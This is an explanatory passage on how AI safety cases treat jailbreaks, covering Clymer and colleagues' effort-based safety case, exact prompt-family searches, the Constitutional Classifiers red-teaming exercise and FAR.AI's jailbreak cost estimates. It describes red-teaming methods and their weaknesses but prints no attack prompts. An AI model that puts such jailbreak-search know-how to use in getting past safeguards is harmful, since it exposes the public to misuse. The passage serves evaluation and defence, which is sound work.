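A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim in the example by Clymer and colleagues is that, with safeguards, the assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level", which they measure as expected large-scale harm. The example doesn't include a claim that no jailbreak exists. To support the main claim, their hypothetical developer measures how long red-teamers need to get answers to a set of harmful requests, then estimates how many would-be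 attackers that effort would deter.

Several of the supporting claims resemble the premises of an absence claim:

- The harmful requests are representative of what attackers would ask.
- The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.
- The model behaves in testing as it does in deployment.
- The red-teamers are on average more competent than the novices who are expected to attempt misuse.

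The last claim has no equivalent in an exact search, which covers the whole family regardless of the attacker's skill. A missed jailbreak in the family makes an absence claim false, but it undermines the safety case only if it makes misuse easy enough to push the expected harm above the limit. The developer also keeps testing after release and commits to correcting the deployment within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit.

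An exact result could support such a case by proving that no prompt in a listed set works. By itself, it wouldn't raise the estimate of the effort an attacker needs. If red-teamers found a jailbreak in six hours, ruling out 120,000 other prompts doesn't make that jailbreak any harder to find.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports a large red-teaming exercise on Anthropic's filters, is similarly cautious. Red-teamers were paid once they had obtained half the detail an unprotected model would give, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The grading method also did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker, and red-teamers tended to exploit the grading rather than the filters.

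When FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard, finds no jailbreak, it estimates what finding one would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists, and adds, "That is not a certificate of safety." The estimate assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random.
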